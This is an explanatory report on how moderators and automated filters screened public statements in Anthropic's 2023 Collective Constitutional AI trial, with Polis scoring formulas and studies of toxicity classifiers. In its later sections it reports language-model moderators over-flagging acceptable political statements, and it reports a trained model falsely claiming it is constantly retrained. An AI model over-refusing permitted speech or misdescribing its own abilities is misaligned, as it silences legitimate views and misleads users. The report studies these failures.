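# How moderation filters screen public statements before an AI constitution is drafted

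## From public statement to AI principle, and where statements can be lost

An AI constitution is a written list of principles that a developer uses to train or steer an AI system. A developer can write one alone or involve the public. In a public process, people submit short proposals (statements), other people vote on them, and the developer turns the statements with broad support into principles. Open submission also brings in spam and abuse, so someone has to moderate, which means deciding which statements voters see. Moderation rules fall roughly into harm filters, which remove statements judged hateful, offensive, toxic or dangerous, and scope filters, which remove statements judged irrelevant, infeasible or outside the question. In the best-documented case, a 2023 trial with about 1,000 Americans, people applied the rules by hand, without a classifier. Anthropic, which makes the Claude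 models, ran that trial with the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public input into AI.

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) introduced the training method of the same name, which uses a short list of principles to train a relatively harmless assistant without human labels for harmful outputs. According to Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, a blog post about the 2023 trial, a grader model is given a prompt, two possible responses and a principle such as "Choose the response that is most respectful", and picks the response that fits the principle better. These choices are used to train a preference model, which then rewards the assistant during training for the preferred kind of response. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its own list of standalone principles with a long explanatory document, which Claude also uses to generate training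 data. An Anthropic speaker quoted in the Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026) conceded that Claude does not always follow the document.

### Submission

The 2023 trial ran on Polis, an open-source web application for collecting opinions, which Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) describe in detail in *Polis*. Whoever sets up a Polis conversation (the owner) writes the question and can add seed statements so that the first participants have something to vote on. Participants see one statement at a time and vote agree, disagree or pass. They can also write their own statements of up to 140 characters, according to *Participants*, by the Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit behind Polis.

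One participant in 2023 wrote, "The ai should give clear and concise answers." *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), the research paper on the trial, prints this statement and what became of it, so readers can follow it most of the way.

Participants first had to pass a screening for familiarity with generative AI, then vote on 30 statements (or all of them, if there were fewer) before the site accepted a new statement from them. Huang and colleagues added the 30-vote rule to reduce duplicates and nonsense. Anyone who stopped before reaching that threshold could not submit a statement, so their view could be lost without anyone rejecting it. A conversation's owner can also turn off participant submissions entirely, according to the Computational Democracy Project's *Conversation Configuration*.

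The trial had 21 seed statements, seven of them drawn from Anthropic's existing constitution. In pilots without seeds, participants were confused and proposed things outside the scope of the exercise. Huang and colleagues think the seeds made little difference to the outcome, since 275 statements remained after moderation and only the earliest voters were especially likely to see the seeds. That is a fair point about exposure, but it doesn't rule out that the seeds influenced what those early voters wrote.

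### Moderation before the vote

Under strict moderation, the default in Polis according to the Computational Democracy Project's *Moderation*, no participant sees a new statement until the owner approves it. Under permissive moderation, everyone can see a statement as soon as its author submits it, and the owner can take it down later. The project recommends strict moderation for owners who embed Polis in their own website, because otherwise a participant can put profanity directly on the page.

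Under the permissive scheme, a statement may collect some votes before the owner removes it, and those votes give at least a hint of what people thought. Under the strict scheme, nobody votes on a statement that the moderator rejects or never reviews.

The practical reason to moderate is that participants have limited attention. The Computational Democracy Project reports that they vote between 20 and 60 times on average, while a large conversation can contain 1,000 statements or more. Participants don't read everything, so every vote on "lol whatever" is a vote that some other statement does not get, and a single junk statement can waste thousands of votes. In the 2023 trial, participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Spread evenly, that is about 34 votes for each statement submitted, or about 139 for each of the 275 that passed moderation. The smaller of the trial's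 two opinion groups held roughly a third of the participants, so its opinion of a typical statement would rest on about 12 votes without moderation, which is a small sample, and nearly 50 with it.

Filtering out spam is easy to defend. The Computational Democracy Project also advises owners to reject duplicates, unless the nuance differs, and statements that contain more than one idea, since a voter might agree with only half. It advises owners to split a double statement and resubmit the parts as seeds. The project's example of a duplicate is not clear-cut. If "We need better traffic management" is already in, the owner should reject "Traffic management has been really bad". But the second statement is a complaint rather than a demand, and a person could agree with either one without the other.

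Conversation owners add their own rules. The University of Melbourne's *Polis conversation moderation* lists profanity, hate speech, private information, irrelevance and duplication as grounds for exclusion, along with factual claims that are hard to verify. According to the same page, the protocol may vary depending on who runs the conversation. Even rules that seem mild can remove many statements. In the Taiwanese consultation on Uber that Small and colleagues describe, 98 of nearly 200 statements remained after moderators removed those that were unclear, irrelevant or already covered. Polis did not yet choose which statements to show first, so its makers advised heavier moderation then than they do now. They also concede that even light moderation "can introduce bias" and that the platform relies on benevolent moderators.

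A mistaken rejection is hard to undo. According to the Computational Democracy Project's guidance, participants aren't told whether the moderator accepted their statement, so an author who doesn't know about the rejection has no reason to complain. The moderator can't reverse a rejection either. The text can return only if the owner copies it and pastes it in again as a seed statement through the admin panel. The data file described in the Project's *Export* keeps the text of every statement with a code for accepted (1), moderated out (−1) or unmoderated (0), but has no column for the reason.

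### Which statements get votes

"The ai should give clear and concise answers" got through moderation. Acceptance makes a statement eligible for votes, but Polis still has to choose what each participant sees next, and it does so at random with unequal weights. Small and colleagues give the weight of a statement as

$$\text{Priority} = \left[P_{\text{agree}} \cdot (1 - P_{\text{pass}}) \cdot (1 + E) \cdot (1 + 2^{\,3 - N/5})\right]^2$$

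Here $P_{\text{agree}}$ and $P_{\text{pass}}$ are the estimated chances that a participant agrees or passes, $N$ is the number of votes so far, and $E$ measures how strongly agreement with the statement separates people on the opinion map. The last factor favours new statements. It starts at 9, falls to 2 after 15 votes and then approaches 1.

Because of the square in the weighting formula, a statement that half the voters pass on has about a quarter of the weight it would have with no passes and everything else equal. That makes sense if people pass because the wording is muddled, but the Computational Democracy Project's *Comment Routing* mentions an open discussion about whether expert statements also attract passes because of their technical language. A statement can therefore receive few votes without any moderator touching it, although any accepted statement may still come up for any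 participant, as the project's *Semi Randomly* explains. Statements that arrive just before closing may also end with only a few votes, according to the project's *Closing Commenting Early*.

### Grouping voters and scoring consensus

Polis first sorts voters into opinion groups based only on their votes, rather than simply ranking statements by total agreement. It builds a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, coding agree as +1, disagree as −1 and pass as 0. It drops people with fewer than seven votes and fills each remaining gap with the average vote on that statement. Principal components analysis then reduces the table to a two-dimensional map on which people who vote alike sit close together, and a clustering algorithm divides the map into two to five groups. It found two groups in the 2023 trial.

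The score that decides a statement's fate is group-aware consensus: the product, across opinion groups, of each group's estimated probability of agreeing with the statement. For a statement $s$ and a group $g$, with $A_g$ agree votes out of $N_g$ votes in that group,

$$P(\text{agree} \mid g, s) = \frac{1 + A_g}{2 + N_g} \qquad\qquad \text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

The added 1 and 2 set the estimate to one half when there are no votes. Passes count in $N_g$, so an "unsure" vote lowers the score just as a "disagree" vote does.

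Take two invented statements and two groups, the larger casting 98 votes on each statement and the smaller casting 48.

| | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | All voters | Group-aware consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement X | 97 of 98 (0.98) | 9 of 48 (0.20) | 106 of 146 | 0.98 × 0.20 = 0.20 |
| Statement Y | 71 of 98 (0.72) | 35 of 48 (0.72) | 106 of 146 | 0.72 × 0.72 = 0.52 |

Both statements have 73 per cent support overall, but X scores far lower because one group opposes it. This is deliberate. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, which uses a slightly different name for the same measure, describes it as a guard against the tyranny of the majority and notes that even one small, united group can keep a statement from scoring well. The project also cautions that the score depends on how the software draws the groups, which in turn depends on which statements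 were there to vote on.

In 2023, Huang and colleagues took statements from the top of the ranking until they had 95 distinct ideas, which put the effective cut-off at 0.723. They chose 95 to match the number they had counted in Anthropic's existing constitution, because they thought a similar length would make training more likely to succeed. A longer document would have lowered the cut-off. With two groups, a statement needs about 85 per cent agreement in both to reach 0.723, and Statement Y would have failed. The median score was 0.70, so at least half of the statements that reached the voters fell short. A statement that is submitted late or otherwise gets few votes can fail even with unanimous support. With only four votes in each group, all in favour, it scores (5/6)² = 0.69.

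Voters reject the statements that fail at this stage, and anyone who doubts the results can recount the votes, which Huang and colleagues published. "AI should be an ordained minister" failed because too few voters agreed with it. Two of the seed statements, one ranking the common good above individual preferences and the other ranking individual liberty above collective welfare, failed because the opinion groups did not agree on them. A statement that a moderator removed under the strict scheme can't be checked this way, because the public never voted on it. It might have scored 0.2 or 0.9, and the moderator rather than the public decided that it did not belong.

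### Merging and rewording

The statement about clear and concise answers met the threshold, as did "AI should be easily understandable". Three team members independently merged overlapping statements and settled their differences by consensus. They combined these two statements and put the result in the format that the training method uses. The statements lost little in becoming the seventeenth of the finished constitution's 75 principles, under which the model should choose the response that is "most easily understandable, and that gives clear and concise answers".

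Other statements won their vote but lost part of their content when the drafters merged them. One participant wrote that the AI should "show concern for all" and should stick with facts without injecting its opinion. After merging, only the preference for facts over opinion was left. Merging kept the constitution close in length to one that had already worked, and it prevented popular ideas from counting several times. But Anthropic acknowledged that keeping the duplicates would in some sense have preserved majority opinion better, and was not sure it had made the right choice.

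### Counting a filter's mistakes

Of these ways to lose a statement, removal by a moderator is the one developers might automate. Bhatia and Sukthankar (2024) tested language models as moderators for Polis, partly because reliance on human moderators makes it hard to include a large share of the public. A classifier typically scores each statement, and those that score above a threshold are removed. Measuring how well this works requires counting both the statements that breach the process's stated criteria and those that do not. Removing a statement that does not breach the criteria is called over-removal.

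| | Filter removes | Filter admits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaches the criteria | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Acceptable | 47 | 893 | 940 |
| Total | 101 | 899 | 1,000 |

The false positive rate is the share of acceptable statements that the filter wrongly rejects, here 47 out of 940, or 5 per cent. Precision is the share of the filter's rejections that were correct, here 54 out of 101, or 53 per cent. An owner who hears only the false positive rate will think the filter careful, though nearly half of the statements it rejected were acceptable. Acceptable statements vastly outnumber bad ones in this example, so even a small error rate among them produces many wrong rejections.

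Raising the threshold makes the filter more lenient. It might now remove only 40 of the 60 bad statements, and 9 of the acceptable ones. The false positive rate drops to about 1 per cent and precision rises to 82 per cent, but 14 more bad statements reach the voters. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how much harm a bad statement does compared with the loss of a good one. We can't determine that from these figures, nor can we use them to decide who sorts the statements into the two rows. Spam is easy to sort, but two careful people applying the same written rule may put a statement about religion or immigration in different rows, and the filter's measured error rate will then depend on which of them did the labelling.

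## What the Collective Constitutional AI trial removed, and who decided

In the 2023 trial, 1,002 American adults submitted 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after moderation. Huang and colleagues described the moderation in an October 2023 post on Anthropic's website and in a 2024 research paper. According to the post, the Collective Intelligence Project moderated "unilaterally", using criteria that it and Anthropic had chosen beforehand. Because people made the decisions, the trial can't show how an automated filter would have treated the same statements.

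### Who applied the criteria

Anthropic planned to train a model on the resulting constitution and compare it with one trained on its own constitution, so it made sense for someone else to judge the individual statements. But Anthropic helped choose the criteria, and the separation may have been looser than "unilaterally" suggests. In the paper's contributions note, Huang and colleagues credit Saffron Huang and Divya Siddarth of the Collective Intelligence Project with running the collection of public input, "with input from" Liane Lovitt of Anthropic. They don't say whether her input extended to moderation.

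*It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026), a study of 119 Polis conversations, lists the seed statements, the invitations and the policy for accepting or rejecting statements among the choices through which the organiser shapes the outcome. In the trial, the two organisations made all of these choices. According to the instructions, any participant who thought a good rule was missing would "have a chance to add it for others to vote on". The instructions did not mention that a moderator would first decide whether others could vote on it, although the site also had a separate FAQ section.

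The team seems to have checked its later decisions more carefully, or at least described those checks in more detail. Two people independently broke the statements down into distinct ideas, and three merged the duplicates. Moderation removed about 850 statements, far more than any later step, but Huang and colleagues don't mention a second reader or any measure of agreement between moderators.

### Two versions of the criteria

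The grounds for removal in the post differ from those in the paper.

| Ground for removal | Blog post (2023) | Paper (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Hate and offence | Hateful | Hateful or offensive |
| Nonsense | Yes | Yes |
| Duplication | Yes | Yes |
| Irrelevance | Yes | Yes |
| Poor wording | Poorly formatted | Too badly phrased to be understood |
| Technical infeasibility | Yes | Not listed separately |
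| Product capabilities rather than values | Yes | Not listed |

The first row is a harm filter. A statement can offend many people without being hateful, so a moderator has more room to remove a harsh opinion about religion or immigration under the paper's wording than under the post's.

The paper and the post may differ less over scope than they seem to. In the paper, Huang and colleagues give two examples of irrelevant statements, one that the AI should report illegal activity and one that it should keep up with current events, and explain that a constitution alone can't make a model do either. The paper's "irrelevant" therefore seems to include what the post calls technically infeasible. That stretches the meaning of the word, since a rule about reporting crimes is plainly relevant to how an AI should behave.

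The team does not specify which wording of the criteria the moderators worked from. An outsider checking for over-removal must therefore choose between two sets of criteria, and some statements would pass one and fail the other.

According to the paper, the team based its criteria on two guides to moderating Polis, one by the Computational Democracy Project and the other by the Crowd Wisdom Project. A version of the second guide, dated July 2023, excludes hate speech, irrelevance and spam, much as the trial did. It also bars misinformation and gives participants a right of appeal, but the trial's criteria include neither provision. Leaving out the misinformation rule probably made the trial more open to contested views, because the moderators did not have to decide which claims were true. Neither guide has a rule about technical infeasibility. The team seems to have added one because it was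 writing rules for a model.

The moderators weren't especially strict about statements about product capabilities. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* lists the finished principles. One favours the response that is "as smart as possible", and others favour the most creative response and the more convenient one. These principles read at least as much like wishes about a product as like values.

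Another principle favours the response that most indicates learning from mistakes. When Huang and colleagues asked the model trained on the public constitution whether it could learn new things, it answered "Absolutely!" and added that its creators were constantly training it on new data. The model trained on Anthropic's own constitution replied that its knowledge did not change after its initial training. The moderators had rejected a statement about current events because a principle cannot give a model news, but they accepted one about learning, which seems to have led the model to claim an ability it lacked.

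### Why the fall of three quarters is not a measure of over-removal

Moderation removed 852 of the 1,127 statements, or 76 per cent. That is a larger share than in the Taiwanese consultation on Uber, where about half of the statements remained, but it may not be unusual. In the conversations that Gelauff studied, participants had access to less than half of the statements people had generated, although access can also depend on when a person takes part.

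The 76 per cent includes duplicates and nonsense, probably a lot of both, so it is not an error rate. When a thousand people answer the same question, many will write that an AI should be honest, and the team's pilots had produced rambling text unrelated to AI. The moderators missed some duplicates, such as "AI should not have bias" and "The AI should be unbiased", which the team merged after the vote.

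Some of the 852 rejected statements may also have been accepted in reworded form. The Computational Democracy Project advises rewording double statements by rejecting them and resubmitting the new text as seeds. If the team reworded any statements this way, each would count among both the rejected and the accepted.

The published figures are slightly inconsistent. Huang and colleagues write in one place that participants contributed 1,127 statements and in another that they submitted 275. The 275 may include the 21 seed statements, in which case only 254 came from participants. The reported average of 34 votes per person is the average per submitted statement, and the average per person is 38. These discrepancies are small compared with the cut of 850 statements, but they make it harder to work out from the totals how the statements were moderated.

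Huang and colleagues don't break down the removals by reason, which would be much more useful. They published their code and the data from before and after processing. But if the trial's files follow the Computational Democracy Project's standard format, which has no field for the reason, anyone who wanted a count would have to read about 850 statements and infer which rule the moderator had applied. That would be fairly easy for gibberish and exact duplicates, but much harder for a statement that was both clumsy and contentious, since the moderator could have objected to either. The team also doesn't specify whether it used strict or permissive moderation, so it is unclear whether the data include any votes on the removed statements.

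Even careful moderators could have removed many acceptable statements. Suppose that 95 per cent of the removals were correct and that all 275 remaining statements were rightly kept. The moderators would then have wrongly removed about 43 of 318 acceptable statements, a false positive rate of 14 per cent. If 99 per cent of the removals were correct, they would have wrongly removed about nine, a rate of 3 per cent. When a filter removes three times as many statements as it keeps, its false positive rate can be substantial even if its precision is high. The 95 and 99 per cent figures are invented, and the trial's totals are compatible with both.

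### The removals that the team disclosed

The post and the paper together quote four of the removed statements, or about one in 200. Three were requests for things that a constitution can't supply. Two of these are in the paper, one on reporting illegal activity and one on current events. The third, in the post, was for the AI to draw on "the latest and most updated database". The fourth, also in the post, is more contentious. Its author wrote that "AI should be restricted from those with a criminal record" and then asked for a design that limits illegal uses of the product.

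Huang and colleagues don't explain which criterion this statement breached, and several could apply. Access to a service is managed through accounts, and a training method that picks the better of two responses can't enforce it, so the moderators could have classed the statement as infeasible or as a point about product capabilities. It also contains two ideas, which is a reason for rejection in the Computational Democracy Project's guidance but not in either of the trial's own lists. It doesn't look hateful, but a moderator could have found it offensive to treat everyone with a conviction as a likely offender.

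The moderators followed the criteria in the post if they removed the statement because a constitution can't control access. But if they removed it because they disliked the view, they went against the Computational Democracy Project's advice. Its *Extremism* advises moderators not to remove opinions they consider extreme unless they are abusive or hateful. The project argues that a Polis conversation exists partly to find out whether an opinion is extreme, and that if half the population agrees with it, the moderator shouldn't have called it extreme. People disagree about how far a conviction should restrict someone's later life, and a vote would have shown what these participants thought.

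The moderators could have kept half of the statement by splitting it. Losing the second half mattered little, because other participants made similar proposals and the finished constitution includes a principle favouring the response that "least encourages unlawful acts". But the first half was about who may use the AI, which none of the 75 principles deals with, and nobody knows how the participants would have voted on it.

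The team did not publish an example of a statement it removed as hateful or offensive. All four disclosed removals are at least arguably about scope. The two accounts describe the standard only with the words "hateful" and "offensive", so readers cannot tell where the moderators drew the line between an offensive statement and an unpopular one. Legitimate but contentious moral and political views are most at risk from this judgement.

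### Rewriting instead of deleting

According to the paper, the moderators rewrote statements instead of deleting them where possible. One participant wrote "Never sexually harass", which the moderators changed to "The AI should never sexually harass users." The revised statement received enough support to enter the constitution. Anthropic lists it there as the tenth principle, a preference for the response "least likely to be viewed as sexual harassment by users".

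The moderators' rewording preserved an idea that a strict format rule would have excluded, but it also changed the meaning slightly. The original statement doesn't specify a victim, so it could cover an AI that helps one person harass another, while the moderators' version covers only users. The final principle changes the meaning again, from what the AI does to how users perceive it. Few people would object to these changes, but the participants voted on the moderators' words, and Huang and colleagues don't mention asking the statement's author about the rewording.

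Rewriting is riskier when the statement is contentious. Suppose someone writes "AI should stop lecturing people about politics" and a moderator changes it to "AI should be politically neutral". The second version is politer and would probably win more votes, but it drops the complaint about lecturing, so a model could satisfy it and still lecture people, as long as it treated all sides equally.

The team gives only this example and no count, so it is hard to know how much the moderators rewrote. They evidently had limits, because they did not split the statement about criminal records, which would have taken little more effort than turning "Never sexually harass" into a full sentence.

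### Contentious statements that reached the vote

The moderators admitted some controversial statements, including one that AI should not be trained with the principles of DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion), a subject of fierce political dispute in the United States. According to Huang and colleagues, this statement was left out of the constitution because too few participants agreed with it. "AI should have emotion" and "AI should not give advice" also reached the vote and failed for the same reason.

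Among the 21 seed statements, the organisers also included eight that they tagged as potentially controversial, as the paper's appendix shows. Three of these were that the AI should prioritise marginalised communities, that it should rectify historical injustices, and that it should protect free speech even when the content might be harmful or offensive. Participants could therefore vote on contested positions from more than one political direction, but most of those positions did not get enough support to be included. Of the eight, only the statement against endorsing conspiracy theories has a clear counterpart among the 75 principles.

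The organisers' choice of seed statements is evidence against the idea that they wanted to keep politics out. It is weaker evidence about moderation, because the seeds didn't need a moderator's approval. The statement on DEI is the clearest published example of a participant's politically charged statement passing moderation. It shows that the moderators did not ban the subject, but they may have rejected ruder or less grammatical statements of the same point.

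Huang and colleagues do not report what share of the political statements submitted by each camp the moderators removed, excluding duplicates and gibberish. That comparison is needed to tell whether the moderators treated the camps alike.

### How far disclosure answers the objection

Huang and colleagues acknowledge in the post that some moderation decisions were clear and others were subjective. "Reasonable people can disagree with our decisions," they write, and they think it is important to be transparent. They also point out that teams usually leave such judgement calls undisclosed or discuss them too little.

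This is a respectable defence. To illustrate its moderation, the team published the statement about criminal records, which invites disagreement, when it could have chosen gibberish. It set its criteria in advance, which makes it harder to invent a reason for removing an unwelcome statement. It also released the data from before processing, so sceptics can do their own check.

But the disclosure came after the vote, too late to help anyone whose statement the moderators had wrongly removed. The team did give participants a form for reporting negative experiences and, according to the paper, received no such reports. That is weak reassurance, since Polis doesn't normally tell participants that a moderator has rejected their statement. People also can't properly disagree with a decision unless they know the reason for it, and the team gave no reason in the case where it matters most.

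Readers who don't go to the post or the paper may not learn about the removals. Anthropic's document setting out the public constitution reports 1,127 contributed statements and 75 principles but omits the figure of 275. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) does not mention moderation in its announcement and refers readers to Anthropic's post for the method. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper, describes the researchers as "whittling down" the participants' suggestions to 75 principles, which does not distinguish the statements that moderators removed from those that voters rejected.

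The paper has a similar gap, because Huang and colleagues leave moderation out when they discuss how their own choices might have made the principles less representative of what the public wants. They name the selection of statements by consensus score, the merging of duplicates and the rewording into principles. Elsewhere they concede that moderation "involved a certain amount of judgment". They also present the method as a step towards a fair process on the grounds that every participant has "an equal ability to express their views and vote". That is true of voting on the statements that Polis offered but less true of expressing a view, because the moderators decided which participants' statements anyone else would see.

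## How automated harm filters work, and why they flag contentious views

The 2023 trial produced about 1,100 statements, few enough for people to read. A process with a hundred times as many would probably need software for at least the first pass. No published study seems to have tested a harm filter on statements written for an AI constitution, so the evidence comes from news comments, social media posts and artificial test sentences. Many of those texts are ruder than the usual proposal about AI, so the filters' error rates on them are a poor guide to how often filters would err in a constitution process, though the causes of the errors are more likely to be the same.

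### Scores and thresholds

The older kind of harm filter is a trained classifier. Its developers collect comments, have people label them as acceptable or not, and train a model to predict the label from the words. The model gives each new comment a score, usually between 0 and 1, and the software compares that score with a threshold set by the operator.

The best-known example is Perspective API, which Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched in 2017. A website sends it a piece of text and receives a probability score for "toxicity" and, on request, for insults, threats, profanity or attacks on identity (Rieder and Skop, 2021, *The fabrics of machine moderation*). The website's operator decides how to use the scores. Jigsaw reported 500 million requests a day in a 2021 press release. The New York Times used the scores to decide which comments its moderators should read first and to approve those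 most likely to pass. The gaming platform FACEIT used them to issue warnings and bans, which players could appeal to a human moderator. Jigsaw discourages clients from leaving the whole decision to the software, according to *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025).

A toxicity score predicts how readers would react to a text. Researchers commonly define a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. Neither version of the 2023 trial's criteria includes anything that broad. "AI should refuse to help anyone get an abortion" is politely worded, but many people would call it unreasonable, and some would leave a discussion over it. A classifier that had learned the definition perfectly might therefore flag the statement, even though it should pass by the standard of the process.

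A filter that applies the same threshold to everyone can still treat groups differently. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, gave an open-source toxicity classifier two sentences about a man pointing a gun at a woman, identical except for one word. The classifier scored the sentence 0.68 when the man was Christian and 0.90 when he was Muslim. A threshold of 0.70 would remove only the second sentence, even if the operator who chose it never thought about religion. This single pair of sentences, from a small study, illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how often it matters.

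Perspective API is closing. According to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service stays active until 31 December 2026, but Jigsaw handled usage requests only until February and offers no direct help with migration. A group planning a new consultation would have to choose another tool. The closure also affects researchers, many of whom used Perspective scores to measure toxicity. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) discusses what they can learn from losing it.

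### Policy prompts

*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) reports that platforms are replacing such classifiers with language models that apply a policy prompt. The operator writes a policy describing what to reject, for example "statements that are hateful or offensive". For each new statement, the software sends the model the policy and the statement in one input and asks whether the statement breaches the policy. The model generates an answer, and the software reads the verdict from it.

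The prompt can be very short. In *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked their models only whether they thought a comment was toxic, yes or no. ShieldGemma, Google's moderation model, also takes a written policy and computes a score from the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next word. Meta's LlamaGuard 3 uses a list of 14 hazard categories, labels the text safe or unsafe, and gives the category.

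With a language model, the operator of a constitution process could paste in the process's own criteria and change them in a minute, whereas a classifier trained on comments labelled for "toxicity" needs new labels and retraining to apply a different rule. But a written policy can't anticipate every case, as Chance and Chang point out, so the model has to resolve ambiguities case by case. The criterion "hateful or offensive" left the trial's human moderators a lot of room for interpretation, and it leaves a language model at least as much.

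Thresholds matter in this design too. Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rate 30,000 news comments that human raters had found acceptable, on a scale from 1 (not toxic) to 5 (extremely toxic). Removing everything rated 4 or higher would wrongly reject 502 comments, or 1.7 per cent. Removing everything rated 3 or higher would wrongly reject 5,394, or 18 per cent, more than ten times as many.

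### What a short statement leaves out

A Polis statement is short, and a filter that receives only the text has no information about who wrote it or why. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, classified the comment "Yes you are" as toxic when it appeared alone. The same words are harmless after "Am I on the list?" and insulting after "I'm not an idiot". A filter's classification of such a comment depends on which kind of context is more common in its training data, and blunt sentences on the internet often come from arguments.

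Trained classifiers and language models both have difficulty judging short statements without context. A classifier learns which words tend to appear in comments that people labelled toxic, and in a short text a single word can account for most of the score. A language model can take more of the sentence into account, but if it sees only that sentence, it has to guess the context.

The context a filter fills in is sometimes visible in its explanations. Wang and colleagues asked a GPT model why "I hope you have no children in school" was toxic, and got the answer that the comment probably came from someone trying to belittle another person's parenting. The comment could equally be a parent's remark about a bad school or a school closure. The researchers found such explanations vague and formulaic, though their prompt presupposed that the comment was toxic and left little room for the opposite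 answer. Still, an operator who asks a filter to justify its rejections may well get similar explanations, which sound plausible but rest on guessed context.

Statements about AI are often less ambiguous than replies in a comment thread, because every participant is answering the same question. This helps a filter only if the operator includes the question in the prompt. Without the question, the filter might classify "They should be shut down if they lie" as a threat against a group of people rather than a proposal about chatbots.

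### Words that name a group

Hartmann and colleagues audited five commercial moderation services in 2024, sending them over five million queries. They used four collections of texts that people had already labelled as hateful or acceptable, in roughly equal numbers. The table gives their results for three. Civil Comments consists of news comments, HateXplain of short, mostly explicit posts, and SBIC of posts in which the prejudice is often implied.

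| Service | Civil Comments: acceptable flagged / hateful missed | HateXplain: acceptable flagged / hateful missed | SBIC: acceptable flagged / hateful missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 8% / 8% | 44% / 20% | 13% / 25% |
| Google Natural Language | 58% / 2% | 77% / 4% | 50% / 22% |
| Microsoft Azure | 20% / 28% | 61% / 10% | 32% / 42% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17% / 26% | 41% / 9% | 9% / 53% |
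| Perspective API | 3% / 21% | 42% / 21% | 22% / 55% |

On the same news comments, false positive rates ranged from 3 per cent for Perspective API to 58 per cent for Google's other service. On different texts, Perspective API's rate was 42 per cent. A vendor's claim that its filter has a low false positive rate is therefore of little use unless the vendor describes the texts used to measure it.

The Civil Comments figures may overstate how well the services perform. Hartmann and colleagues included only news comments on which all the human raters agreed. This makes the labels more trustworthy but leaves out contentious statements, which are the ones raters disagree about.

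To find out what caused the errors, the researchers took sentences that mention a minority group, replaced the group's name with that of the corresponding majority, and compared the scores. A service that scored sentences only on what they said about people should have given both versions about the same score. Most minority names raised the score. The effect was largest for LGBTQIA+ terms, particularly "gay", which scored 0.24 higher on average than its majority counterpart, enough to raise a sentence's score from 0.5 past a threshold of 0.7. Names for Latin American groups, however, scored lower on average than their majority counterpart in most of the tests.

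Two of the researchers also read a sample of 928 texts counted as wrongly flagged and sorted them by the likely reason. Depending on the service, between 6 and 27 per cent were neutral sentences that scored high because they named a group. Another 6 to 9 per cent were counter-speech, replies that argue against hatred and often repeat some of its words. The two readers judged that between 2 and 13 per cent were hateful after all, so some of the measured over-removal was a disagreement about labels.

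Proposed constitution rules about fair treatment have to name the people they concern. "AI should treat gay couples like any other couple" and "AI should not promote gay marriage" come from opposite camps, but both contain the word "gay." A classifier that puts too much weight on that word may flag both, and how many statements each camp loses will depend partly on how often its members name the group. The bias against certain words is well documented, but it doesn't necessarily amount to a bias against one political side.

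The services also missed a lot of hateful text. On a fourth collection, ToxiGen, whose partly machine-written sentences imply prejudice without slurs, Perspective API wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of the acceptable texts but missed 75 per cent of the hateful ones. Positive words such as "lucky" and "health" helped hateful sentences pass. A demeaning proposal in polite language could therefore pass such a filter more easily than a defensible one in blunt language.

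### Politics without offensive words

Wang and colleagues examined language models in more detail, using comments and posts from three collections (Civil Comments, SBIC and IsHate) that human raters had not labelled toxic, offensive or hateful. They had GPT-4o-mini sort these texts by whether they contained an insult, slur or profanity, then asked GPT-4o for a yes-or-no verdict on each.

| Collection | Flagged, with an offensive term | Flagged, without one | Share of false positives without one |
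|---|---|---|---|
| IsHate | 3,122 of 4,264 (73%) | 1,080 of 13,605 (8%) | 26% |
| SBIC | 2,315 of 6,462 (36%) | 1,686 of 23,457 (7%) | 42% |
| Civil Comments | 674 of 1,381 (49%) | 1,589 of 28,619 (6%) | 70% |

Offensive terms made a wrong rejection far more likely, but Wang and colleagues report that roughly half of all false positives contained no offensive term. The share ranged from 26 per cent in IsHate to 70 per cent in Civil Comments. Only about one in twenty of the acceptable news comments contained an offensive term, so even a low error rate on the rest produced most of the mistakes. Proposals for an AI constitution probably contain offensive terms even less often. If so, most of the statements that a filter like this wrongly rejected would contain none, and asking participants to avoid offensive language would prevent few of these errors.

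The researchers repeated the test on Civil Comments with eleven models, including GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and small open models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. Every model had a higher false positive rate on comments with offensive terms than on those without. The commercial models produced fewer false positives than the open ones, and larger models generally produced fewer than smaller ones.

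To find out what the clean comments had in common, Wang and colleagues used an indirect method. They took acceptable comments of fewer than ten words that a model had flagged and asked the same model who was most likely to have made each comment, and in what situation. Then they measured whether the imagined scenario was closer to a given topic than the comment itself was. Similarity here is the cosine between two embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. For a topic $t$, a comment $c$ and its scenario $s$,

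$$g(t) = \text{sim}(t, s) - \text{sim}(t, c) \qquad\qquad I(t) = P(g > 0) - P(g < 0)$$

If 70 per cent of a model's scenarios move towards politics and 30 per cent move away from it, the index $I$ for politics is 0.4. But a model might bring politics into everything, including comments that it considers harmless. The researchers therefore calculated the index separately for acceptable comments that the model had passed, and subtracted:

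$$\Delta I(t) = I_{\text{flagged}}(t) - I_{\text{passed}}(t)$$

Debate, conspiracy and politics had strongly positive differences in all three models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 8B), so the models tended to place the comments they had wrongly flagged in a political argument. Political topics stood out more than race or gender. The difference for education was negative, and those for the workplace and healthcare were small. The healthcare keywords included abortion, the closest the study came to a contested moral question, but the topic was so mixed that its weak result is little evidence about abortion itself.

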